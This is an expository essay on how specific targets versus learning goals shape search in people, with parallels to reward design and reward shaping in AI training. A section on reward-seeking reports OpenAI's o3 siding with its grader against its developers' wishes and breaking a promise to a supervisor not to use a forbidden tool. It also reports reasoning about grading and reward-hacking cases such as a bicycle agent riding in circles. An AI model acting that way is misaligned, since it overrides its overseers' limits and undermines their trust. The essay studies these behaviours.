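Some readers may see further support in *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2024), a review of 27 studies. Process goals, which concern how to carry out an action (such as keeping the elbow in during a throw), improved performance by 1.36 standard deviations. Performance goals (such as a personal best time) improved it by 0.44, and outcome goals (such as winning) by 0.09.

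But an athlete given a process goal is usually told what to do, while a person given a learning goal has to find out. The sport results therefore show that directing attention to technique helps, but provide little evidence about whether searching for strategies does. The review also found no significant difference between specific goals (0.37) and non-specific ones (0.72), which is surprising because specific, hard goals are central to goal-setting theory.

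### Is a target worse than no target?

Researchers other than Latham and his collaborators have also found that a target can do harm. Besides Kanfer and Ackerman's work, Rohe and colleagues cite two studies in which specific, hard goals led to worse performance than do-your-best goals. In one, Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989) asked people to predict stock prices. People whose goal was to get within $10 of the actual price did worse than people told to come as close as they could.

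However, specific, hard goals usually improve performance on complex tasks, though by less than on simple ones. Schmidt cites a 1987 meta-analysis by Wood, Mento and Locke in which such goals improved performance by 0.77 standard deviations on simple tasks and 0.41 on complex ones. Many of the people in those studies may have already known how to do the task, so the average does not rule out harm to beginners.

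The comparison also depends on what "do your best" means. Schmidt points out that in Winters and Latham's study it meant producing as many schedules and strategies as possible, which is partly a learning goal. In the phone simulation, it referred only to market share. This difference could help explain why people told to do their best outperformed people with a target in the first study but not in the second. It can't be the full explanation, because in the 2001 scheduling study, people told only to complete as many schedules as they could also did better than people with a target.

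The evidence most strongly supports the claim that a person working alone on a new, complex task often does better with a learning goal than with a hard performance goal. The average advantage is probably closer to 0.4 standard deviations than to 0.6, and some of it may come from hints or from targets that were out of reach. The evidence for making the learning goal specific is weaker because the results for individuals and teams conflict. A performance goal is worse than no target for some tasks and some beginners, but the evidence does not support this as a general rule about complex tasks.

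## Does a specific target narrow people's search, and how?

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for why a target sometimes makes people do worse on a new, complex task. The attention account is that monitoring their progress leaves people too little mental capacity for the task. The tunnel vision account is that they consider only what seems to serve the target. The scramble account is that they try many strategies but drop each one before they can tell whether it works. Seijts and colleagues use "scrambling" to describe what they expect of a new professor who must reach a high score in student evaluations before learning how to teach.

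These explanations make different predictions about whether search declines in amount, breadth or orderliness. Amount is how many options people try or how much information they gather, and breadth is how different those options are. A search is orderly if people can learn from its results, for instance because they change one thing at a time and keep a record.

| Account | Amount of search | Breadth of search | Orderliness of search | Who or what suffers most |
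|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Falls | Falls | Falls | Beginners, and any second task |
| Tunnel vision | May not change | Falls | May not change | Whatever the target leaves out |
| Scramble | Rises | May rise | Falls | People who cannot yet judge a strategy |

### Does a target use up attention?

As people practise a task, they combine its steps into longer sequences and eventually do much of it without thinking, which frees attention. Kanfer and Ackerman therefore expected a target to hinder beginners the most, because beginners have the least attention to spare.

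The airport experiments partly fit this prediction, since the target helped trainees who had studied the rules and hurt those who had practised only keystrokes. But DeShon, Brown and Greenis (1996) point out in *Does Self-Regulation Require Cognitive Resources?* that the studies behind the attention account had not directly measured or manipulated how much attention a target takes. They did this by giving people a second task alongside the main one. If monitoring progress takes attention, people with a target should do worse on the second task. Instead, people with specific, difficult goals did at least as well on it as people told to do their best, even when the two tasks together pushed them to the limit of what they could process.

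This is the most direct test of the attention account, and it is evidence against the claim that monitoring always takes attention away from other work. It doesn't rule the account out, because a target may also make people try harder, and the extra effort could hide the effect of monitoring.

The airport results also have a rival explanation. Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012) reproduced the effect of the target in CLARION, a computer model of the mind that separates explicit processing, such as applying a rule one could state, from implicit processing, such as using a practised skill. In the model, a target changes the balance between the two, and this is enough to produce the differences in performance. The simulation does not show that the same change took place in the trainees.

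### What the target leaves out

A goal is supposed to draw attention to whatever serves it, but Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, in *Goals Gone Wild*, argue that it can also blind people to everything else that matters. (They also argue that targets encourage cheating.)

In an experiment by Staw and Boettger (1990), students proofread a paragraph for a business school brochure, which contained both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students told specifically to correct the grammar or the content.

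The goal in that experiment named only one part of the job, so students unsurprisingly neglected the other. A target of 21 percent market share is different, because everything that helps the company gain customers also serves it. If such a target narrows search, it must do so by making people try fewer ways of reaching it.

Ordóñez and colleagues also write that someone focused on a performance goal is less likely to try alternative methods, and they offer the airport experiments as an example. But the number of planes that trainees landed does not show how many methods they tried. In the phone simulation, where the computer recorded part of the search, students with a target bought slightly more information than those told to do their best. In one of the studies that Ordóñez and colleagues cite to show that goals inhibit learning, people with a target searched for strategies more than people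 without one.

### Predicting stock prices

In *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989) expected hard targets to stop helping, or even to do harm, on new tasks that people can approach in many ways. They asked students to predict the stock prices of 100 companies from three pieces of information about each one. The students had to work out how much weight to give each piece, so a change in the weights indicated a change of strategy.

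In the first experiment, 34 students predicted prices, trying either to do their best or to come within $10 of the actual price. The second experiment, with 88 students, added easier targets of $20 and $30, as well as a target that tightened from $30 to $10, by $5 every 20 predictions. In the third, 30 students did the same task as in the first, but with a different formula linking the information to the prices. Specific, difficult goals made the students' predictions less accurate and led them to search more for strategies.

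Shapiro's (1990) master's thesis, *Goal Setting, Cognitive Ability and Task Strategy*, describes the results in more detail. In the second experiment, students with specific goals changed strategies more often in the early predictions than students told to do their best, which seemed to partly explain their lower accuracy. In the third, students with the hard target again changed strategies too often. Earley and colleagues concluded that searching was ineffective because the task allowed more strategies than anyone could test.

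A made-up example shows how frequent changes can do harm. Suppose that one prediction rule has an average error $5 smaller than another, but that errors on individual predictions vary around the average with a standard deviation of $15. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a student who tries each rule on n companies will pick the better rule with probability

Φ(5 / (15√(2/n))),

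where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. With two companies per rule, the probability is 63 percent, not much better than tossing a coin. With 20 companies per rule, it is 85 percent. Over 100 predictions, a student could test 50 rules on two companies each or five rules on 20 companies each. Testing 50 rules involves more search, but the student would learn very little about any of them.

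A hard target may encourage switching rules because nearly every attempt misses it. If one rule is usually off by $18 and another by $25, both will usually fail to come within $10. A student who judges each attempt only as a success or failure has little reason to keep the better rule, while a student trying to come as close as possible may notice that $18 is an improvement. The experiments did not test this explanation for the switching.

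The three experiments were also small. The second had the most students but divided them among five goals, leaving fewer than 18 per goal on average. The experiments' main strength is that the same pattern appeared in all three, including when the prices followed a different formula.

### When more searching helps

Changing strategies doesn't always hurt the performance of people with a target. Shapiro describes another experiment from 1989, by Earley, Lee and Lituchy, that compared a specific, hard goal, a learning goal and a do-your-best goal. The learning goal was advice to concentrate on developing an effective strategy rather than on the outcome. People with the hard goal or the learning goal spent more time developing and changing their strategies than people told to do their best, and they performed better.

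The difference may depend on whether people could recognise a good strategy. In the experiment by Earley, Lee and Lituchy, people with the hard goal or the learning goal developed specific criteria for judging their strategies. Those trained in the task changed strategies less often, while those with a hard goal and no training struggled to find a strategy that met their criteria.

Other studies in Shapiro's review had similar findings. Smith, Locke and Barry gave groups a six-session organisational simulation. Groups with specific, challenging goals tended to perform better than groups told to do their best in every session except the first. More planning time was associated with better performance only when the planning was good. Earley, Lee and Hanson surveyed 347 employees and found that goals encouraged people to develop strategies for complex jobs, but that people needed experience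 to judge whether a strategy was effective.

So a target can motivate people to look for better methods without giving them the knowledge to recognize them. This is also a reason to be cautious about the scramble account, since the same amount of switching could be wasteful for a beginner and useful for someone with training.

### Searching for a result or for rules

Research on problem solving helps explain how people can search a lot and still learn little. In this research, a specific goal is an exact end point, such as a location in a maze. A nonspecific goal leaves the end point open, for example by asking people to find out whatever they can.

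Sweller and Levine (1982), in *Effects of Goal Specificity on Means-Ends Analysis and Learning*, gave people mazes and other puzzles that followed a simple rule. People who knew where a maze ended tended to head for that point, and learned less about the rule than people who did not know. Knowing the end point lets people use means-ends analysis, in which they compare the present situation with the goal and choose a move that reduces the difference. They often work backwards from the goal. For example, a student who must find a car's speed looks for a formula that contains speed, sees that it requires the acceleration, and then looks for a way to find that.

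Sweller later argued that this method leaves little capacity for learning, because people have to keep in mind the goal, the present situation, the difference between the two, and any intermediate goals. His explanation resembles the attention account, except that the burden comes from how people solve the problem rather than from checking their progress.

*Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001) reports a result that fits this explanation. In the study, 40 younger and 40 older adults practised on a computerised maze. The younger adults did better in every condition, but their lead was much smaller when people knew the finish only in general terms. If older adults have less spare mental capacity, a specific end point should hinder them more.

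*The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure* (Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak, 1996) puts more emphasis on what people are searching for. It distinguishes searching for settings that produce a desired outcome from searching for the rules by which each setting affects the outcome. Participants controlled a simulated tank of sea animals by changing conditions such as the temperature and saltiness of the water. People who knew from the start how many of each animal they would have to produce tended to adjust the conditions to get closer to those numbers. People without a target more often tested ideas about how the tank worked. Both groups later reached the original target about equally well, but the people who had explored without a target did better when given a new one.

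A person can reach a specific target without learning the rule that produces the outcome. Suppose a system has two dials, set to a and b, the outcome is y = 2a − b, and the target is 10. A person turns both dials and finds that a = 4 and b = −2 produce 10. These settings would also produce 10 if the rule were y = a − 3b, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two rules.

A person searching for the rule might instead set a to 1 and b to 0, which gives 2, and then set a to 0 and b to 1, which gives −1. Both results are far from 10, but if the person knows that the outcome is a sum of fixed multiples of the two settings, these two trials reveal the rule. Suppose the target then changes to 20 and the second dial gets stuck at 0. The person who knows the rule can set a to 10 at once, while a person who found only a successful combination has to search again.

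Geddes found a similar difference in a doctoral thesis, *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (1997). People interacted with a simulated person whose responses followed a hidden rule. Those told to look for the pattern learned the rule. Those told to control the responses remembered individual cases, both successful and unsuccessful. People given both goals remembered only the successful cases, so in this experiment, telling people to look for the pattern was not enough to make them learn the rule when they also had a target.

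However, searching for rules can put people at a disadvantage if they don't find them. Pretz and Zimmerman, in *When the goal gets in the way*, had people predict how a balance scale would tip with different weights at different distances from the centre. A nonspecific goal led some of them to discover the rule. Among those who did not discover it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. A review, *Goal Specificity and Learning*, also describes research in which specific goals helped people learn. According to one theory in the review, the effect depends on how well the goal suits what people have to learn.

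Motivation may also play a part. Vollmeyer, Rheinberg and Burns suggest that failure on a difficult, complex task could affect people's strategies by lowering their motivation, so they measured motivation during the task. This measure is useful because a specific end point in these experiments is not necessarily a hard performance goal. A maze's finish can be easy or difficult to reach, whereas goal-setting researchers usually choose a level that most people will miss.

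### Paying people to run a lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, the economists Ederer and Manso (2013) recorded people's choices in enough detail to compare how widely they searched. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, from more than six million possible combinations.

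A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it required a product that was sweet, pink and cheap instead of sour, green and expensive. Moving there without changing at least two other things lowered profits. People could therefore make small improvements to the manager's recipe or risk some poor rounds to find something better.

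Ederer and Manso paid one group a fixed wage, a second group half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third group half the profits from only the last ten rounds. Early failures therefore did not reduce the third group's pay. The table shows profits in francs, the experiment's currency, with 100 francs worth a dollar.

| Measure | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Share of later profits only |
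|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Share of first ten rounds spent outside the business district | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| People at the best location in the last round | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Average profit per round | 102 francs | 96 francs | 111 francs |
| Average time on each decision | 24 seconds | 30 seconds | 31 seconds |

People paid for all their profits explored less widely than people paid only for later profits, but they thought about each decision for just as long. They mostly refined the manager's recipe. People with a fixed wage tried other locations fairly often, but less systematically. Only 55 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of those paid for later profits. The fixed-wage group also kept varying their recipes in the second half, when they had less time to benefit from a discovery.

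Paying only for later profits has a clear advantage, but the evidence that paying for all profits is worse than a fixed wage is weaker. The differences between the all-profits and fixed-wage groups in early exploration and final location could be due to chance.

Paying people a share of all their profits also differs from giving them a performance goal alone, because it sets no level to reach and makes them lose money when they fail. They may therefore stay with a safe recipe even after noticing the alternatives. Risk aversion seems to have contributed to the result. Among people paid this way, the more cautious half explored less and were less likely to finish at the best location, while caution made no consistent difference among people with a fixed wage. Ederer and Manso warn that another trait linked to caution could be responsible.

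Another version of the experiment included something closer to a target. The experimenters paid 71 people only for later profits, but ended the experiment early for anyone who made less than 800 francs in the first ten rounds. These people spent only 47 percent of those rounds outside the business district, compared with 82 percent without the threshold. Of those who stayed in the experiment, 45 percent finished at the best location. When the experimenters promised another 78 people 250 francs if they missed the threshold, this group spent 59 percent of the early rounds outside the district, and 65 percent of those who continued finished at the best location.

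Ederer and Manso deliberately set the threshold where people could reach it without exploring. A hard performance goal can give people a reason to try something else, because the method they already know may not be good enough. Ordóñez and colleagues cite experiments by Larrick, Heath and Wu in which people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier strategies than people with easier or vaguer goals. A difference in difficulty could help explain why the threshold kept people in the business district while the $10 target made students change strategies so often.

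No replication has yet shown how well the lemonade experiment's results generalize. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The replication was still running when the researchers updated the registration in March 2026.

### Which kind of search suffers?

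There is little evidence that a performance goal reduces how much people search. Earley and colleagues found an increase, and the information purchases in the phone simulation showed no clear change.

How widely people search seems to depend on the target. They search more narrowly when the target covers only part of the job, or when they can reach it safely with a method they already know. A target they can't reach with familiar methods may lead them to try more things. The lemonade experiment provides the clearest measurements of narrowing, but it changed what people earned, so it doesn't show that a goal without pay would have the same effect.

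A hard target on an unfamiliar task is most likely to make people's search less orderly. The students predicting stock prices changed strategies too quickly to evaluate them, and people controlling the simulated tank adjusted it towards the target instead of finding out what each condition did. Both behaviours leave people knowing less than they could have learned from the same effort. Counting the strategies people try would miss this problem, because a student who tests 50 rules on two companies each would appear to be the best explorer.

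## What in AI training corresponds to a specific goal or a learning goal?

In AI training, a performance goal most closely corresponds to an all-or-nothing reward for each attempt, and a learning goal to an exploration bonus. Both matches are loose because a person hears a goal before acting and can think about it, while a reward changes a policy after the action.

### Matching goals with rewards

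Many rewards have no target level. A program that plays a video game for points, for example, gets more reward for 500 points than for 400, and still more for 600. In form, this resembles a do-your-best goal with a precise score attached.

A pass-or-fail reward does have a level. If a programming task requires code to pass ten tests, code that passes nine gets a reward of 0, the same as code that doesn't run at all. Code that passes all ten gets 1, however clumsy it is. But the level applies to a single attempt. Over a whole training run, the algorithm pushes the share of successful attempts as high as it can, with no set level for that share. The best parallel among the human experiments is therefore the $10 target for each stock price prediction, rather than the 21 percent market share target, which applied to the final result of a long series of decisions.

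An exploration bonus rewards a system for finding things out. The total reward is typically

R + βN,

where R is the reward for the task, N measures how unfamiliar a situation was or how much the system learned from it, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. This differs from a learning goal in what it counts as learning. Students in the phone simulation had to find strategies for gaining market share, whereas a bonus for unfamiliar places in a maze is as large for a new dead end as for a new route to the exit. The bonus also comes on top of the task reward, so the system is trained on both at once.

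Rewarding prescribed steps differs from setting a learning goal because it assumes somebody already knows the strategy. A designer who gives a maze program a reward of 0.1 for each correct turn has to know the route. The human equivalent is a coach who tells an athlete to keep the elbow in.

| In training | Closest human equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to be maximised | Do-your-best goal | The reward comes with an exact score |
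| Pass-or-fail reward | Performance goal | The level applies to each attempt, not to the overall result |
| Exploration bonus | Learning goal | The bonus may pay for knowledge that is useless for the task |
| Reward for prescribed steps | Instructions on how to do the task | The reward comes after each step |

### A reward acts after the fact

A student with a target of 21 percent knows the number before making any decisions, and can plan towards it, check the remaining gap or give up. The maze program has no such number to plan with. The reward changes its policy only after a walk, so a large reward at an exit it has never reached does not affect the policy.

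*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the states that an agent tries to bring about from the measures of success that shape what it learns. People act and learn at the same time. The student tries to reach 21 percent and also learns from each year's result. A system whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people often confuse the reward used in training with the goal the trained system pursues. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but that alone gives it no reason to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal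 with rubbish, not a tendency to seek presses.

Turner argues that training can select for systems that earn a lot of reward without producing systems that aim for reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim for it above all. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object it encounters in training, training favours "go to the red object" as much as "get reward".

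*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a similar effect in a toy version of language-model training. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

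Exploration also matters to Turner's argument. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the highest-reward policy, but Turner objects that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The actions a system happens to try therefore partly determine what it comes to pursue.

Turner claims that training on reward does not automatically produce a system that aims at reward, and that in practice reward probably won't be a trained system's main aim. Turner allows that a system could still learn to aim at reward. The essay covers methods like the one in the maze, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. Turner also notes, but does not analyse, that starting from a language model would change the situation. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and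 graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it could think about its reward early, and training could then strengthen that habit.

### Can a model learn to aim at its reward?

Varied training may encourage such a habit, because asking "what will the grader accept?" could help with mazes, essays and computer programs, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough.

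In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at four stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to make the two goals conflict.

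They did this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which, for instance, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party liked, never how a model behaved. The researchers then measured

(share of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share of double quotes when the leaders prefer them).

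A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the test for two other choices of coding style, and also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages of training. Its preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in simple Python exercises but mixed in some other tasks.

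The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

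At the late stage, the model had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. So at this stage, the documents mainly made the model more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

This is evidence that a model can learn to act on an idea of what earns reward, which makes its situation more like that of a person given a goal. It doesn't refute Turner, because the test shows that beliefs about the grader influence the model, but not whether the model values reward for its own sake or would take reward without doing the task. The evidence for a trend also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

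An early attempt to find the effect in another model, the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not succeed. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The training of the two models may differ in some important way, or the measurement may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the method had not worked.

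Neither study measured how many different approaches the models tried. A model that aims to satisfy its grader could search narrowly or widely, depending on what it believes the grader will accept.

### Attention, anxiety and self-confidence

Some explanations of why targets harm people depend on features of human psychology. If a trained system has no counterpart to those features, the explanations can't apply to it, even if its performance suffers in a similar way.

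Language models that reason in writing before they answer may have a counterpart to limited attention. A maze program doesn't monitor its own progress, because the training algorithm does the scoring, but a reasoning model can use part of its written reasoning to work out how someone will grade its answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, found that this kind of reasoning became more common during part of o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In one test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify records, this kind of reasoning became more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

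If the total amount of reasoning is fixed, thoughts about grading must replace other thoughts. But the researchers did not test whether thoughts about grading replaced useful ones or made the model worse at difficult tasks. A model can also often reason for longer, whereas the air traffic trainees had to deal with a new plane every seven seconds. Even in people, DeShon and colleagues did not find that a target took attention away from a second task.

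Anxiety has no obvious counterpart in training, since nothing in the rule that updates the maze program's policy behaves like worry. A language model learns from human writing, so it could imitate an anxious person after reading a demanding target in its instructions, but it would be responding to the words rather than to the reward.

The nearest thing to self-confidence is the average recent reward, b, because it measures how well the system has been doing. But a low b has almost the opposite effect to low self-confidence. A person who fails 99 times may become discouraged before the hundredth attempt, whereas a low b increases the effect of a success on the program. The update rule weights a success by R − b, where R, the reward, is 1. If nine attempts in ten succeed, b is 0.9 and a success counts for only 0.1. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, b is 0.01 and a success counts for 0.99.

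Commitment doesn't fade either, because the training run generates another batch of attempts however badly the last one went. The danger in training is instead that every attempt in a batch fails, since the maze program then learns nothing from it, while a student who misses the target can still study what went wrong.

### How the level of a target changes search

Other explanations don't depend on psychology. A target can change which options are worth trying for any learner that treats "good enough" differently from "as good as possible". The simplest example is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs.

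Suppose that option A always gives a reward of 0.6. Option B has a 20 percent chance of always giving 0.9, and otherwise always gives 0.3. A single try of B reveals which it is. On average, that first try gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is 0.18 less than A. But in one case out of five, the learner gains 0.3 on every later choice, for an average gain of 0.06 per later choice. Three later choices make up the initial loss, so a learner maximizing its average total reward breaks even at four choices in all and should try B if it has more than four.

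| Number of choices | Average total if the learner never tries B | Average total if it tries B first, then keeps the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.36 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 65.76 |

Now the learner has a target for each choice and stops searching once an option meets it. With a target of 0.5, it never tries B, because A already meets the target. This lowers its total payoff over 100 choices by 5.76 on average. With a target of 0.8, it always tries B, because A can never meet the target. It does so even if it has only one choice, when trying B lowers the average payoff from 0.60 to 0.42.

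A target can thus narrow search when a familiar option already meets it or widen search when none does, and either change can be a mistake. Likewise, the lemonade stand's easy threshold reduced exploration, while the $10 target for stock prices kept students switching strategies.

Training a policy on a pass-or-fail reward gives a different result, which shows why such a reward is an imperfect match for a target. Suppose the policy starts by choosing A and B equally often, and earns 1 whenever its payoff reaches the pass mark and 0 otherwise.

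| Pass mark | If B pays 0.9 | If B pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both options pass, so the policy does not change | Only A passes, so the program learns to choose A |
| 0.8 | Only B passes, so the program learns to choose B | Both options fail, so the policy does not change |

With a pass mark of 0.5 and a good B, the program keeps choosing B half the time but never learns that it is better, so it earns 0.75 on average instead of 0.9. With a pass mark of 0.8 and a poor B, it also keeps choosing B half the time, and earns 0.45 instead of 0.6. In both cases the program earns less because the reward doesn't distinguish between the options, not because it searches too little.

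### Good enough in theory

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Researchers have since worked out how much exploration satisficing requires when an option's payoff varies between tries, so that one try doesn't show how good the option is.

The usual yardstick in bandit problems is regret, the total amount that a learner loses by not always choosing the option with the highest average payoff. A learner that wants the best option can never entirely stop checking the others, because a run of bad luck may have hidden the best one. A classic result by Lai and Robbins is that the number of times it must choose each worse option grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. If payoffs follow a bell curve, the minimum is roughly

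(2σ² / Δ²) × log T,

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, Δ is how much less the worse option pays on average and T is the number of choices. If σ and Δ are both 0.3, this comes to about 14 tries in a thousand choices and 28 in a million. Exploration becomes rare, but it doesn't end.

In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) replaced the goal of finding the best option with the goal of finding one whose average payoff meets a chosen target, at a chosen level of confidence. If the target is so high that only the best option meets it, the learner still has to find the best option. If the learner must be certain, it never stops exploring, because no finite number of tries can provide certainty. If it accepts, say, a 5 percent chance of being wrong, it can settle on an option after a finite number of tries.

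Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) showed in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that when several options meet the target, the losses of a learner that demands certainty need not grow with the logarithm of T. Reverdy and colleagues had concluded that they must, but their proof relied on a result about learners that must find all the good options, whereas a satisficing learner needs only one.

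Their own rule is simple. The learner tries every option once. After that, if any option's average so far meets the target, it chooses the option with the highest average. Otherwise it chooses at random. They count a loss only when the chosen option's true average is below the target. If the best option beats the target, the expected loss from each option that falls short is at most

d + 2/d + 2d/e²,

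where d is how far that option falls short and e is how far the best option exceeds the target. The number of choices does not appear in the formula, so the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues.

The guarantee weakens as the target approaches the best available payoff. If d is 0.2, reducing e from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the last term from 10 to 40. Michel and colleagues do not know whether such a term is unavoidable, but this weakening fits the intuition that a barely reachable target is harder to learn from.

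An impossible target does lasting harm only if the learner has no way to abandon it. Under the simple rule, once the averages have settled below the target, the learner chooses at random indefinitely, like a beginner who keeps changing strategies because none is good enough. Michel and colleagues avoid this with a second rule, under which the learner also makes an optimistic estimate of each option, higher for options it has tried less. If even the optimistic estimates fall below the target, the learner ignores the target and looks for the best option in the standard way. Its loss compared with always choosing the best option is then at most logarithmic.

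These results concern separate choices, whereas each turn in a maze affects which turns come next. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner apply satisficing to problems like the maze. They point out that many reinforcement learning tasks have plenty of good solutions and no clear best one.

A pass-or-fail reward does not by itself make a learner satisfice. Michel and colleagues cite work by Abernethy and colleagues in which a learner earns 1 when a payoff exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The limits on its losses still grow with the logarithm of the number of choices, as in the standard problem, because the learner is trying to pass as often as possible. Reverdy and colleagues turn this into satisficing by adding a second threshold for how often the learner must pass. A programmer could similarly stop training a model once its code passes the tests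 90 percent of the time, but would have to set that threshold separately from the tests.

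## Does reward shaping widen or narrow a system's search?

A system rewarded only for complete success may never discover how to succeed. Suppose a maze has n junctions in a row, each with two options, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A system that chooses at random needs 2ⁿ attempts on average to succeed, or about a thousand for ten junctions, a million for 20 and a billion for 30.

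If the program also gets a small reward for each correct turn, it can learn the junctions one at a time. If it remembers which turns earned a reward, it makes at most one mistake per junction, so it finds the way out of a maze with 20 junctions within 21 walks. Extra reward for intermediate steps is called reward shaping. Here it narrows the search in an entirely useful way, because the program soon stops trying turns that lead nowhere.

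However, designers seldom know every correct turn, so they usually reward something easier to measure, such as getting closer to the goal. A system can often do well on that measure without finishing the task.

### A bicycle that rides in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

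Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four places leading to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move along the row towards the goal. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. The program can always increase its total reward by repeating this loop before it finishes, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

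### Paying for net progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, rewards count the same whenever they arrive, and F is the change in potential.

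Suppose γ is 1 and the program goes from A to B to C and back to A. Its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Around any closed loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping rewards sum to zero. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places still add 3 to each step forward, but they also subtract 3 from each step back. A loop of one step each way now has a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added any shaping rewards.

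The same cancellation explains why the best policy stays the same. Over a whole attempt that starts at s₀ and ends after T steps at s_T, the extra rewards, with later ones discounted, add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on where the attempt started, so it cannot make one policy look better than another. Any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and nearly best policies stay nearly best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form makes the wrong policy best in some tasks.

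They tested the method on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, where each move went in a random direction 20 percent of the time. Using an estimate of the remaining steps as the potential substantially shortened learning. An ideal potential would equal the reward the best policy could still earn from each situation, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task.

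The theorem covers which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy. The maze program, for example, learns only from R − b, the reward minus its recent average. If potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every walk's reward, R and b change equally and their difference stays the same, so the program would still need about a thousand walks to find the exit. This kind of shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm evaluates individual steps as well as whole attempts.

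### Stuck behind a wall

Rewarding closeness can also trap a system when the best policy is still to reach the goal. If the goal is one metre behind a long wall, a program that walks up to the wall ends very close to it, while one that sets off around the wall first gets further away. If most early attempts run out of time before they get round the wall, training makes the program walk up to the wall and stay there. The reward is deceptive in the same way as the maze's side door, but here the designer added it to help the program learn.

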